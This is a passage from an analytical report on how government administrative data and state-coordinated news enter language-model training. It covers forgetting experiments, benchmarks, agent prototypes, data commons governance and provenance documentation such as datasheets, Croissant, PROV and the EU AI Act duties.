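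However, unlearning may have removed more than the government pages. The text the researchers protected was a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law, and their only control question was about welfare in the United States. Neither tested whether the models had also lost facts about British benefits learned from other sites. If they had, the 42.6 per cent figure overstates the models' dependence on government pages. A useful comparison would have been to make the same models forget charity pages about the same benefits.

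Only one person marked the answers, and at least one mark looks wrong. Before unlearning, a Llama model generated an answer for a single parent in which Universal Credit would fall by the amount of their Child Benefit, and the paper presents this answer as correct. Child Benefit does not count as income under the Universal Credit rules, although it does count towards the cap on a household's total benefits. One marking mistake among 190 answers would not change the average much, but a second marker could have shown how common such mistakes were.

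Majithia and Simperl also tested whether models knew figures from data.gov.uk. They picked five datasets, including stop and search rates and injuries to rail workers, and prompted the models with questions, unfinished sentences and unfinished tables. The models gave the right figure in 5 of 195 attempts. All five correct answers were for the share of English households with a working smoke alarm, and in three of them the prompt already included the figures for five other years.

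The paper's conclusion that data.gov.uk "is not a data provider for AI" is stronger than its test supports. The Gemma and Qwen models also did badly on two widely reported control figures, the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK population. The chat versions declined to answer 13 of the 15 questions about the five datasets, and a refusal doesn't show what a model has learned. The conclusion is still plausible. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, held 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk in April 2024, according to the Open Data Institute, but the figures themselves are often in separate files for download, which web crawlers are less likely to collect.

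### Newer models and gov.uk

Nobody seems to have repeated the forgetting test on larger models. Simperl (2026) still relied on the original results in her March lecture, *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI*.

The closest follow-up, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), measures models' accuracy without removing anything from the models. A language model wrote 22,066 questions and reference answers from gov.uk pages. Each of 11 models then received between 500 and 7,355 of the questions and had to rely on what it had learned in training. The score combines the share of a model's claims that the reference answer supports with the share of the reference facts that the model covers, and a perfect score is 1.

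| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.71% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 |

Most answers scored well, but the means are lower than the medians because a minority scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2 had the best median of these five models and the worst mean. A user can't easily tell the bad answers from the good ones, because the models almost never declined to answer.

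The scores may be too generous. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five models whose size is public, also acted as the judge, and it gave itself a higher average score than it gave ChatGPT 5.2. Claude's answers contained about 17 more claims than the reference answers, which are typically about 500 characters long, yet Claude's average score is possible only if the judge accepted at least 77 per cent of its claims. Majithia and colleagues checked a sample of 100 outputs and found only minor differences between the judge and human markers, so the problem may be small.

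All these models now have stronger successors, but even a high score wouldn't show where a model had learned the answer. A department can use the benchmark to find out which of its rules models get wrong, but not whether rewriting its own page would help.

### AI agents in a prototype library

Many models can now act as agents that search for a dataset, open it and write code to analyse it, rather than answering from memory. The Open Data Institute built NDL-Lite, a prototype of the National Data Library, to see how well this works with British public data. According to Simperl's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, NDL-Lite contains 38 gigabytes in over 100,000 files from six public sources.

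When the data was good, the prototype worked quickly. In one demonstration, an agent combined official data on electric vehicle chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates, and in under a minute produced a short report on business opportunities in rural charging. Data from the Office for National Statistics had clear titles and consistent formats, so agents could find and use it even without attached descriptions.

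Crime data caused more trouble. A search for crime statistics returned datasets with promising titles, but many came from single local authorities, and an agent could not combine them. One important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk had not been updated since 2018. A newer version existed, but the prototype could not fetch it through the statistics office's automated service. As a result, an agent would struggle even to follow recorded crimes through to charges or convictions, according to Horton (2026) in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*.

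When official data were hard to find or interpret, agents turned to news articles and commercial databases. The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes this as happening "often", and Simperl's account gives no rate. The institute has long campaigned for better government data, and its case would be stronger if it counted how often agents used these other sources and how often the figures they found there were wrong. The error count matters because a newspaper that correctly quotes this year's official figure is a better source than an official file from 2018.

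The prototype tested whether agents could use the files, not whether the files were accurate. Even a current, well-labelled crime dataset would omit crimes that victims never reported or that officers failed to record.

### State-coordinated news in training data

The staff who write a benefits page gain little from slanting it, but governments have more to gain from influencing what people read about their leaders. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how that influence affects language models. The studies concern news, not administrative records.

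Waight and colleagues began with two collections of Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that researchers had traced to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They compared these with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages, by looking for shared runs of five words. The threshold for a match was a similarity of 0.2. Two articles have that similarity if each contains 300 different runs and they share 60 of them (60 ÷ 300).

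About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

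The training data of commercial models are secret, so the researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the same wording. They gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude did so for 3 to almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the wording was in the models' training data, though not that it was collected from an official site.

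Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further pretraining Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on a random selection of other Chinese web pages. They asked each copy, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics and used another model to rate whether the answers were more favourable to the government than those of the original Llama.

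After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's answers were more favourable. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the answer was that China is a democratic country. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and some from the state's scripts.

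This experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The researchers trained Llama on the news at the end of its pretraining, and the last training data a model receives tends to influence it more. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into a far larger collection. The researchers did get similar results when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

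The researchers could not alter the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the judges could not tell the original language. For questions about China, nine research assistants on average judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for questions about other subjects. With a language model as judge, the figure was 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with real questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

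The final audit covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its official language. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had less press freedom. This is a correlation, and people in such countries may write more favourably about their government for other reasons, including fear. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive in those languages generally.

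Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best fits all six. They identified only some of the text that the Chinese state shapes, and nobody can observe how a commercial model would answer without training on any of it. They think the influence so far has probably been unintentional. The models in the main audits are old, but Waight and colleagues report replicating three of the studies with the newest models available at publication.

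### From news to official records

The studies of Chinese news support the limited conclusion that text an institution gives away and repeats in fixed wording can enter training data in large amounts and change a model's answers. The influence is probably greatest where few other people write about the subject in the same language, which fits the result of the forgetting experiment. Training data also contains official material other than news. Waight and colleagues found that 1.65 per cent of the Chinese documents came from government websites or a court news site. That is close to the share that matched state-coordinated news, which they measured separately.

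They also ran a small study of 41 vaccination schedules, which are closer to administrative information than political news is. It suggested that public health bodies can influence models too, again depending on whether the language is mostly confined to one country. A health ministry that publishes the correct schedule in a little-used language would presumably want this influence.

None of this shows that false administrative figures have spread into language models. Favourable news stories change how a model describes a government, but an inflated exam mark is a number in a table, and models are much worse at memorising those than phrases that thousands of websites repeat. The more favourable answers were also not necessarily less accurate, since the judges rated tone and did not check facts.

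A false figure is most likely to enter training data through a press release. Officials in Madhya Pradesh, for example, could have announced that the share of schools with failing grades had fallen from 21 to 3 per cent, and newspapers could have repeated it. Researchers could test the effect by training one copy of a model on articles with the official results and another on articles with the results of the independent retest, then asking both how well the state's pupils read. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with administrative statistics.

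### Looking figures up

A model that answers from memory will be wrong whenever a figure has changed since its training. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures". In one test, they asked ten times in the same conversation, in identical words, for a table of growth rates in seven large economies from the latest issue of an IMF publication, according to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026). Repeating the request is a simple way to check whether a system looks the figures up, because one that does should produce the same table every time.

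The IMF's own system, StatGPT, uses the model to write a query and always takes the number from the official database. If someone asks how fast Italy's economy grew in 2023, the model writes a query with codes for the country, the measure and the year. The model can still pick the wrong code, such as the one for growth in current prices when the user wanted growth adjusted for inflation, but an expert who reads the query can spot the mistake.

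Google had earlier connected its open Gemma models to Data Commons, its public collection of statistics from official bodies. *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) presents two versions of the result, DataGemma. One drafts an answer with a query beside each figure, so that a program can fetch the Data Commons value for comparison. It can check a figure only if Data Commons has a matching one. The other version fetches relevant tables first and answers from them, so it depends on fetching the right table.

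Finding the right dataset is often the hardest step. Simperl reports in a lecture that models without a search tool "do not work for real dataset search tasks", and that searching helps if publishers describe their data well. In a test on 255 datasets from London's data portal, descriptions written by a language model put the right dataset at the top of the results about 20 per cent more often than the publishers' own descriptions. However, a model given only column names and a few sample rows cannot detect that the coding rules changed in 2007, or that staff left some people out. Its description can make a faulty dataset easier to find without warning anyone about the fault.

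Newer tests separate finding a dataset from using it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) names the Eurostat dataset in each of its 30 requests, so an agent only has to write code that selects and processes the right figures. Seventeen requests need a calculation or a ranking, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment, and four depend on choosing the right concept. Code that runs without an error is weak evidence of a correct answer, because it can still return the wrong series.

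*OGD4All* (2026) also tests the search, with questions about 55 datasets from the city of Zurich that must be found among 430. It includes 30 questions that the available data cannot answer. These are valuable because the models in the gov.uk benchmark rarely declined to answer, and a system that always returns a number will eventually return one for something nobody has measured.

These tests treat the official figure as the correct answer. The Eurostat test, for example, takes its answers from copies of the datasets saved on 31 August 2026. This is a sensible way to test retrieval, because later revisions can't change the score, but it means an agent gets full marks for repeating an official error.

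If an agent finds the right dataset 90 per cent of the time and then selects the right figure 90 per cent of the time, it will return the official figure in 81 per cent of cases. Improving both steps could raise that to 99 per cent. But if the improved agent is asked what share of pupils in Madhya Pradesh can answer a set of mathematics questions, and the dataset holds the official marks, it will report about 64 per cent almost every time, although the retest found 25 per cent.

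The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* describes a prototype that lets people question government data portals and trace each answer to its source. Tracing lets a user confirm that the model copied a figure correctly. To learn whether the figure is right, the user would also need to know who made the entry, what they stood to gain, and whether anyone independent had checked it.

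## How data commons are meant to curate public data

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to run public datasets as commons, so that the people who supply and use the data help set the rules and check that others follow them. The idea comes from studies of shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. But most practical advice on curation covers data dictionaries, quality reports and access permissions, and a ministry can follow nearly all of it without giving anyone else a say.

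### What makes a commons last

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the milk but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding cows. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. She studied communities that had shared forests, fisheries and water, some of them for centuries, and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these conditions to AI. The table gives invented examples of each condition.

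| Condition | In a fishery | For a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only registered local boats may fish the bay | A published list states what the data covers and who may use it |
| Taking in proportion to giving | Crews with larger quotas do more harbour repairs | Heavy commercial users help pay for upkeep |
| User participation | Crews vote on the length of the season | Users and the people on record help choose the categories |
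| Monitoring | Inspectors answer to the crews | Auditors answer to users, not to the office that made the records |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a fine, then a ban | A public notice of errors, then loss of a quality mark |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A harbour committee hears complaints within days | People can get a wrong entry changed without going to court |
| Freedom to organise | The state accepts the crews' rules | The law lets a trust or cooperative manage data |
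| Nested layers | Each bay belongs to a regional body | Local, departmental and national bodies each handle their own level |

Copying a file, unlike catching fish, leaves just as much for everyone else. But the labour available to document, correct and host a file is limited, so a dataset that everyone uses and nobody maintains will deteriorate. For the same reason, letting anyone download a file is not enough to make it a commons. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of LAION-5B, a huge open collection of images and captions that originally had no monitoring or sanctions to deal with harmful content.

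State-run resources seldom meet all eight conditions. Garrido-Merchán calls the US National AI Research Resource, which pools publicly funded computing power and data, a "quasi-commons" because officials, rather than users, decide who gets access. The same label would suit a data platform run by a ministry. He also rates graduated sanctions among the least developed parts of AI commons generally, although the ratings are his own judgement.

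### Where the advice comes from

Biomedical research has the longest practical experience with data commons. Grossman (2023), in *Ten lessons for data sharing with a data commons*, defines a data commons as a cloud platform with a governance structure that lets a community manage, analyse and share its data. His main advice is to serve one specific research community and to clean and harmonise the data once, so that each research group doesn't have to repeat the work. The Genomic Data Commons, run by the US National Cancer Institute, fits data from more than 60 cancer projects into one structure. By 2021, more than 50,000 researchers were using it each month. Cancer researchers have similar needs, but a national platform has to serve users as different as tax economists, hospital managers and AI companies.

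People who promote commons for AI put more weight on who makes the decisions. *Launch* (2025), which introduces a blueprint by the GovLab, an American research centre, recommends that data holders design the rules with the people affected and write them into a formal agreement. Tarkowski and Warso of Open Future, a European think tank, want a trusted institution to manage each dataset with its community (*Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, 2024). The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) counts 60 data commons that can support AI. About a third deal with culture, language and the preservation of knowledge, and some hold national statistics. The search was in English, so the count probably misses many others.

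Official advice is mostly about management. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) draw on a review of existing standards and seven interviews with public bodies and outside experts. Many of their recommendations overlap with those for biomedical commons, but each one helps with different faults in the records.

### Stewards and shared data models

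The UK government wants every dataset to have a named owner who is responsible for its quality, for access decisions and for dealing with incidents. A developer who notices that recorded bicycle theft fell sharply one April could then ask the owner about it, although having an owner does not directly remove any fault in the data. But people interviewed for the guidelines said that data owners often have no authority to enforce standards or secure investment. An owner in a central department also has little control over what a police officer writes down.

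A shared data model specifies what a dataset describes and which values each field can contain. It mainly helps when offices classify data differently. *Managing, Analyzing and Sharing Research Data with Gen3 Data Commons* (Barnes, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes software that organisations have used to build over 30 data commons. An administrator writes the data model, and the software then creates the pages for submitting and searching data. The model can limit a field to a list of codes, a range of numbers or a pattern of text.

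New York's records of non-emergency requests to its 311 service show why such limits are useful. Residents report problems such as noise, potholes and heating, and 16 agencies supply the data. *Principles for Open Data Curation* (Tussey and Yan, 2025) examines 6.4 million requests from 2022 and 2023. The official data dictionary lists a "canceled" status that no request has, and it omits "in progress" and "started", which do appear in the data. The file marks missing values in five different ways, and 4,374 entries have invalid postcodes, such as 99999. Software could have rejected those postcodes when staff entered them, but it would accept a valid postcode for the wrong street.

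### Quality measures and recorded rules

The UK government also recommends a quality plan for each dataset, with measures of accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness, validity and uniqueness. A program can check several of these from the file alone. In the 311 data, Tussey and Yan found 12,450 requests that apparently closed before they opened, 95 per cent of them from the Department of Transportation. Another 163,720 opened and closed in the same second.

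A few impossible values can badly distort an average. Eight requests from the Department of Homeless Services contain the date 1 January 1900, which gives durations of about minus 122 years. If 10,000 requests took an average of five days, eight such entries would lower the average to about minus 31 days.

Quality measures are less useful for finding coverage gaps. Completeness often means the share of boxes that staff filled in, so a police file can score 100 per cent even if it is missing half of all thefts. The UK government advises that datasets for AI need not be complete as long as the data they contain is correct. This is reasonable when the missing people resemble the rest, but risky when analysts treat the lack of a record as a sign that nothing happened.

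The most helpful practice for classification breaks is to record business rules, which are the definitions, decisions and assumptions behind the data. With a dated note about the police's new counting rule of May 2023, for example, a developer would know not to treat the change in recorded crime as a change in behaviour. Rules also explain odd patterns. In the 311 data, about 247,000 requests opened or closed at exactly midnight, and the Buildings and Sanitation departments account for 92 per cent of the midnight closures. Tussey and Yan suspect that a program stamps batches of requests with that time. They sensibly recommend asking the agency before correcting anything, though a line in the documentation would have made that unnecessary.

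Recorded rules can also give developers reason to suspect misreporting. For example, a note that teachers marked their own pupils' exams would cast doubt on the marks, though it would not show how inaccurate they were.

### Keeping the detail

The UK government recommends storing data in three layers, called bronze, silver and gold. Bronze is the data as the platform received it, silver is the cleaned version, and gold is summarised for reports and dashboards. The government warns that gold data is generally unsuitable for training, because summarising removes the detail and variation that a model learns from.

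A model trained only on totals can even learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose older people's benefit claims are half as likely to contain an error as younger people's. In one district, 200 of 1,000 claimants are older, and the error rates are 5 per cent for older people and 10 per cent for younger people. In another, 600 of 1,000 are older, and the error rates are 10 per cent for older people and 20 per cent for younger people. Overall, 9 per cent of claims in the first district and 14 per cent in the second contain an error. From these totals alone, a model would learn that more older claimants means more errors.

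But summaries are also the safest way to publish personal data, so the version that anyone can download is likely to be the least suitable for training. Developers will need controlled access to the rest.

Keeping the original records in the bronze layer lets analysts undo cleaning mistakes. For instance, the activity rules that ONS applied wrongly dropped some residents, and an analyst with the original file could try a different rule. Original records also make it easier to recode old entries after a revision or to look for copied exam answers. But they are raw only in the sense that the platform has not changed them, so a stolen bicycle that an officer recorded as lost is still listed as lost.

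Harmonising data can remove detail too. One council might record whether a homeless person sleeps in a hostel, on a friend's sofa or on the street, while another records only that the person is homeless. A shared category makes the two files match but discards the first council's record of where the person sleeps. Anyone cleaning the 311 data must also decide whether to keep detail, because some fields matter to only one agency. For example, only the Taxi and Limousine Commission fills in the taxi pick-up location, which is blank for 99 per cent of requests. Tussey and Yan suggest moving such fields into separate tables, which keeps the information without cluttering the main file.

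They are less cautious about two pairs of street fields that agree in 88 per cent of cases. They recommend deleting one pair, although they could not establish which was more accurate. This and other deletions would make the file 39.5 per cent smaller. Keeping both pairs seems more useful to a developer than a smaller file, since disagreements between them may show which locations are wrong.

Gen3 can keep original files alongside a harmonised version, which avoids much of the problem, but curation is still expensive. Grossman lists it as one of the two largest expenses of a data commons. Curating the data once for everyone saves money, but all users then inherit the same mistakes. If several research groups clean the same file separately and get different results, at least one of them may investigate the difference.

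### Corrections, access and disclosure

Most curation relies on information already in the file. A process for requesting corrections can add new information, because users compare the data with other sources and the people it describes know what happened to them. Tussey and Yan want users to have a clear channel to the 311 team and the agencies. *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (Meroño-Peñuela, Massey and colleagues, 2025) recommends storing feedback in a standard, machine-readable form, so that staff can count complaints and see which datasets most urgently need repair.

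Letting people correct their own records could expose false entries made by officials. It is less likely to expose false entries that benefit the person described, such as an untrue answer on a poverty questionnaire. People missing from the data have no record to correct, and others may not know that a record exists or how an agency uses it. If confident, well-educated people make most of the corrections, the records could become more accurate for them than for everyone else.

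Access rules protect people more than they improve data. The UK government recommends giving staff access according to their role and using data only for stated purposes. Finland's health data authority, Findata, requires researchers to apply for a permit and work in a secure system. Tarkowski and Warso write that someone may accept one use of their data but not another. Rules that people trust could reduce coverage gaps if fewer people opt out. The dispute over Foresight suggests that this trust can easily suffer when doctors believe a project has gone beyond its agreed purpose.

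Strict access rules also reduce use of the data. Grossman's rule of thumb is that each barrier cuts use by a factor of ten, so two barriers would leave one user in a hundred. Even if the true effect is much smaller, fewer outsiders will examine the records and find errors.

Finally, the UK government asks publishers to disclose known biases and say which groups the data represents poorly. Some NHS research datasets already include such notes. This helps with coverage gaps that officials know about, such as the missing military base in Hart, but publishers can't disclose gaps they haven't found. A note that some illnesses are under-recorded only warns developers, while one saying that doctors record 60 per cent of cases in a district lets them correct an estimate. To get that figure, someone has to examine patients independently.

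### Who monitors the state?

In Ostrom's account, monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. A government that collects, edits and releases its own records may instead monitor itself. The checklist in the UK guidelines, for example, is a self-assessment. If ministers began to judge departments by their published quality scores, staff would have a reason to inflate them.

Cleaning cannot replace outside checks, because it finds entries that break a rule, and a false entry may not break any. A file of inflated exam marks from Madhya Pradesh could pass every test of validity, uniqueness and completeness. New York's data could have the same problem, since residents and officials judge how quickly an agency responds by the time between opening and closing a request. Tussey and Yan recommend that software fill in both dates automatically. That would prevent errors such as a closing date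 in 1900, but an employee could still close a request before anyone repaired the road. Preventing false entries usually requires changing how officials collect the data, as the tablets did in Andhra Pradesh.

People whose records the government holds also have less power than the members of most commons. Someone who dislikes how a data trust is run may be able to move to another, but a taxpayer cannot withdraw from the tax records. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, built its language tools from voice recordings that people chose to donate, under a licence that keeps control with the community. People who cannot opt out of government records arguably need more say in how the state uses them.

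A defender of official data can reply that one part of the state can monitor another. In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, a regulator independent of ministers, withdrew the National Statistics quality mark from police-recorded crime. This was close to a graduated sanction, since it damaged the figures' reputation without stopping their publication. Crime recording has improved since the police inspectorate's first checks that year, which is a good example of what outside monitoring can achieve, although other changes may have contributed.

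A statistical regulator would be harder to rely on for AI training data. Its main job is to oversee official statistics, which may not include a file of individual records released to developers. Reviewing methods and documents is also less effective at exposing false entries than going back to what callers told the police, as the inspectorate does.

Users can do some of the monitoring themselves by keeping copies. Archived copies let Freilich and Kesselheim discover the unannounced changes to American health datasets without help from the agencies. But copies only reveal changes made after publication. To catch earlier errors, a platform could require each important dataset to come with an outside check of a small random sample, such as a retest of a few hundred pupils. The check would cost money every year, but it would address misreporting, which most of the other practices do little about.

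### Evidence that curation improves models

Much of the support for these practices comes from experience rather than experiments. Grossman points to the Genomic Data Commons' many users and the more than 100 high-impact publications based on its data. This shows that researchers find curated data useful, but not how much curation improves the accuracy of their results. Tussey and Yan found errors in the 311 data but didn't train a model on it, so they didn't measure how much the errors affect predictions.

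The clearest evidence for a shared data model is Nestor and colleagues' study of intensive care records, in which combining differently coded fields prevented most of the worst losses of accuracy. That supports harmonising data when the recording system changes, at least in one hospital. It doesn't show that cleaning data helps with false diagnoses or missing patients. In the American diabetes survey, a new measurement, the blood test, revealed the missing cases.

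To test curation fairly, researchers would train one model on the original records and another on the curated version, then check both against an independent measurement. Testing them on the curated file would favour the model trained on it.

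## Recording where data came from and how it was altered

Developers can allow for a fault in a dataset only if they know about it, and most never meet the officials who made the entries. A provenance record should pass that knowledge on. For administrative data, it needs to cover who made each entry, what they stood to gain or lose, why the office wanted it, which definition applied at the time, and any later changes.

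A developer using the Leeds bicycle theft data could learn from the record that the station's commanders were accountable for theft figures, that the coding rule changed in April, and that an analyst deleted rows without a home postcode. The developer would then expect the file to undercount thefts, would not read the April drop as a fall in crime, and would know that victims who sleep rough are missing. These facts are much easier to record at the time than to work out five years later.

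### What the main formats hold

The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions, ranging from why the dataset was created to who will maintain it. Several suit government records well, such as whether the data is a sample, what is missing, whether anyone verified what people reported, and whether the raw version still exists.

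Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to fill in datasheets themselves, because automating the answers would spare them from thinking about their choices. They also want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, which a ministry releasing twenty years of school records can no longer do. They state that datasheets are not meant to track provenance or versions, or to prove that the data measures what it should.

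Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files and columns mainly for software to read. An extension adds fields for collection methods and known biases. Croissant can also hold a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Renaming a single column changes the checksum, so a developer who had kept the old one would notice an unannounced edit like those made to American health datasets in 2025. The checksum would not show what had changed or why.

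The PROV model, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, represents a dataset's history as links between entities (such as files), activities (such as cleaning) and agents (people, organisations or programs). For an exam, the mark sheet is an entity, marking is the activity that produced it, and the teacher is an agent acting for the school. Other links connect the mark sheet to the district's file and then to the released version. If the released version has fewer pupils than the district's file, a developer can follow the links to the step that removed the missing pupils, provided somebody recorded it.

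Catalogue metadata is much less detailed. A typical portal entry gives a title, publisher, licence and dates, which help people find a dataset but explain little about how staff recorded the data. A version log lists each release with the date, the change and preferably the reason. It is the simplest of these tools and probably the most useful for identifying classification breaks, but it usually begins when a platform first publishes the data, long after the officer decided whether to record an item as "stolen" or "lost".

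Official statisticians have paid more attention to motives. After police-recorded crime lost its quality mark in 2014, the UK Statistics Authority issued a quality assurance toolkit for administrative data. It directs statisticians to examine how staff collect the data, including any targets that could distort recording. It also directs them to examine their communication with suppliers, the suppliers' checks, and their own checks. The amount of work depends on the risk of errors and on how much the public relies on the figures. However, the results appear mostly in reports about published statistics, so they may never reach someone who downloads a file of individual records. In the United States, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology has extended its advice on communicating data quality to "AI-ready" statistics, which should help keep definitions and warnings attached to the numbers.

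### A record for a file of exam marks

The table gives a provenance record for the mathematics marks from Madhya Pradesh's January 2017 exam, based on what Singh and Berg found. The last column shows where each fact would fit in the standard formats.

| Field | Entry | Nearest standard field |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervised and marked | Staff at the pupil's own school; another school marked Grade 8 | Datasheet question on who collected the data; PROV agent |
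| Purpose | To find pupils who need remedial teaching | Datasheet question on the dataset's purpose |
| Stakes for the recorder | No effect on pay or promotion; superiors see school results and may question low ones | None, though a datasheet question on pay covers part |
| Outside supervision | A monitor for every school, who rarely entered a classroom | Free text only |
| Definition | Share of questions answered correctly; grade boundaries in each year not known | Croissant column description |
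| Changes in recording | From 2016–17, each answer as well as the subject mark | Version log, if it goes back that far |
| Independent measurement | Retest in 283 schools in February 2017: 25.1 per cent correct, compared with about 64 per cent in the official data | Datasheet question on verification, in free text |
| Changes after collection | Not known | PROV activity; version log |

The most serious omission is a field for what was at stake in the results. The closest datasheet question is how the people who collected the data were paid, but a truthful answer would mislead in this case. Teachers' pay did not depend on the results, so a developer might conclude that teachers had no reason to inflate them.

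The question about purpose has a similar weakness because it concerns only the dataset. A ministry preparing a file for AI developers could truthfully answer that the purpose was to support innovation, and the developers would not learn why the exam took place.

Careful authors could describe the retest and the changes in recording in free text, but each would word it differently, so a developer choosing among hundreds of datasets could not easily search for those with an independent check. PROV and Croissant both allow extra fields, so the obstacle is the lack of agreement on their names and contents.

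*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, offers one way to reach that agreement. It sets out standard templates for documenting datasets and models, along with "profiles" that extend them. Statistical offices could write a profile for administrative data with fields for stakes, retests and changes of definition. NIST intends to submit the finished text to an American committee, which can then propose it as an international standard, though any resulting standard will be voluntary.

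One record for a whole file can also be too coarse. In this exam, Grade 8 papers went to another school for marking and the others did not, so the file needs a column showing who marked each paper. With that column, a developer could compare the two sets of marks, much as Singh and Berg did when they looked for signs of cheating.

### Documenting text for language models

Language model datasets contain millions of documents from different sources, so nobody can write a datasheet for each. In June 2024 the non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI gathered 30 researchers and practitioners to agree on better practice. The resulting paper, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that developers explain every step of collection and filtering, release their code, plan how to remove content when its owners object, and preserve datasets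 for the long term.

Baack and colleagues call a dataset replicable if outsiders could build a substantially similar one from the disclosed sources and steps. Replicability is a good test of whether the curators have explained what they did, but not of whether the data are accurate, since outsiders who repeated every step on the exam files would get the same inflated marks.

Removal requests make replication harder, because each removal changes the dataset that earlier developers used. A log of what was removed and when would reduce this problem. Even official identifiers can be unreliable. The US Copyright Office has changed its numbering system several times in the past century, so its numbers are not always unique. As a result, researchers struggle to match renewals to the original applications.

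Common Corpus, an open collection of about two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), puts much of this advice into practice. About a fifth of it, 407 billion tokens, is financial, legal and administrative material, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues call Open Government in *Common Corpus* (2025). Each document is labelled with its licence, language and collection, and the vast majority also have a source address. A developer can therefore leave out one collection or language without rebuilding the rest. The team also describes how it removed personal information and toxic text and corrected scanning errors, and has released many of the tools it used.

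The government collection includes more than 1.36 million PDF files from the AMF (the French financial markets regulator) and the World Trade Organization. A source address can show that an annual report came from the regulator's website, but neither the address nor the licence shows that the company wrote the report itself and has reasons to present its year well.

### Measuring bias instead of describing it

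Datasheets written in prose are hard to compare, so Ceccon and colleagues propose a data bias profile, a set of measurements that would accompany a dataset. It covers missing groups, biased labels, and facts that reveal a person's group, the three problems in their experiments. They tried it on well-known datasets and report that it helped predict which ones would produce discriminatory models and whether standard remedies would work.

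The profile uses only information in the dataset, so it is easy to produce. It should work well for facts that reveal a person's group, which a program can test directly. It works less well for labels, because the dataset alone cannot show whether one group is healthier or doctors miss more of its cases. Ceccon and colleagues present the profile as a proof of concept, and the obvious addition is a field for recording the result of an outside check.

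### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will make some documentation compulsory for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, education and decisions about public benefits. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must have suitable practices covering where their data came from and, if it is personal, why it was first collected. These practices must also cover cleaning and labelling, assumptions about what the data measures, gaps, and possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This happens when predictive policing software learns from the arrests it prompts.

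According to the page's summary, developers should use datasets that are "free of errors", but the binding text requires this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires technical documentation to include, where relevant, datasheets on the provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data.

Neither text mentions what the people who made the entries stood to gain. A developer who took the duty on assumptions seriously would have to consider those incentives, because marks that teachers inflate do not measure what pupils know. But Article 10 applies to the development of the AI system, so a ministry that only supplies the records has no duty under it to answer the developer's questions.

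These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the following dates:

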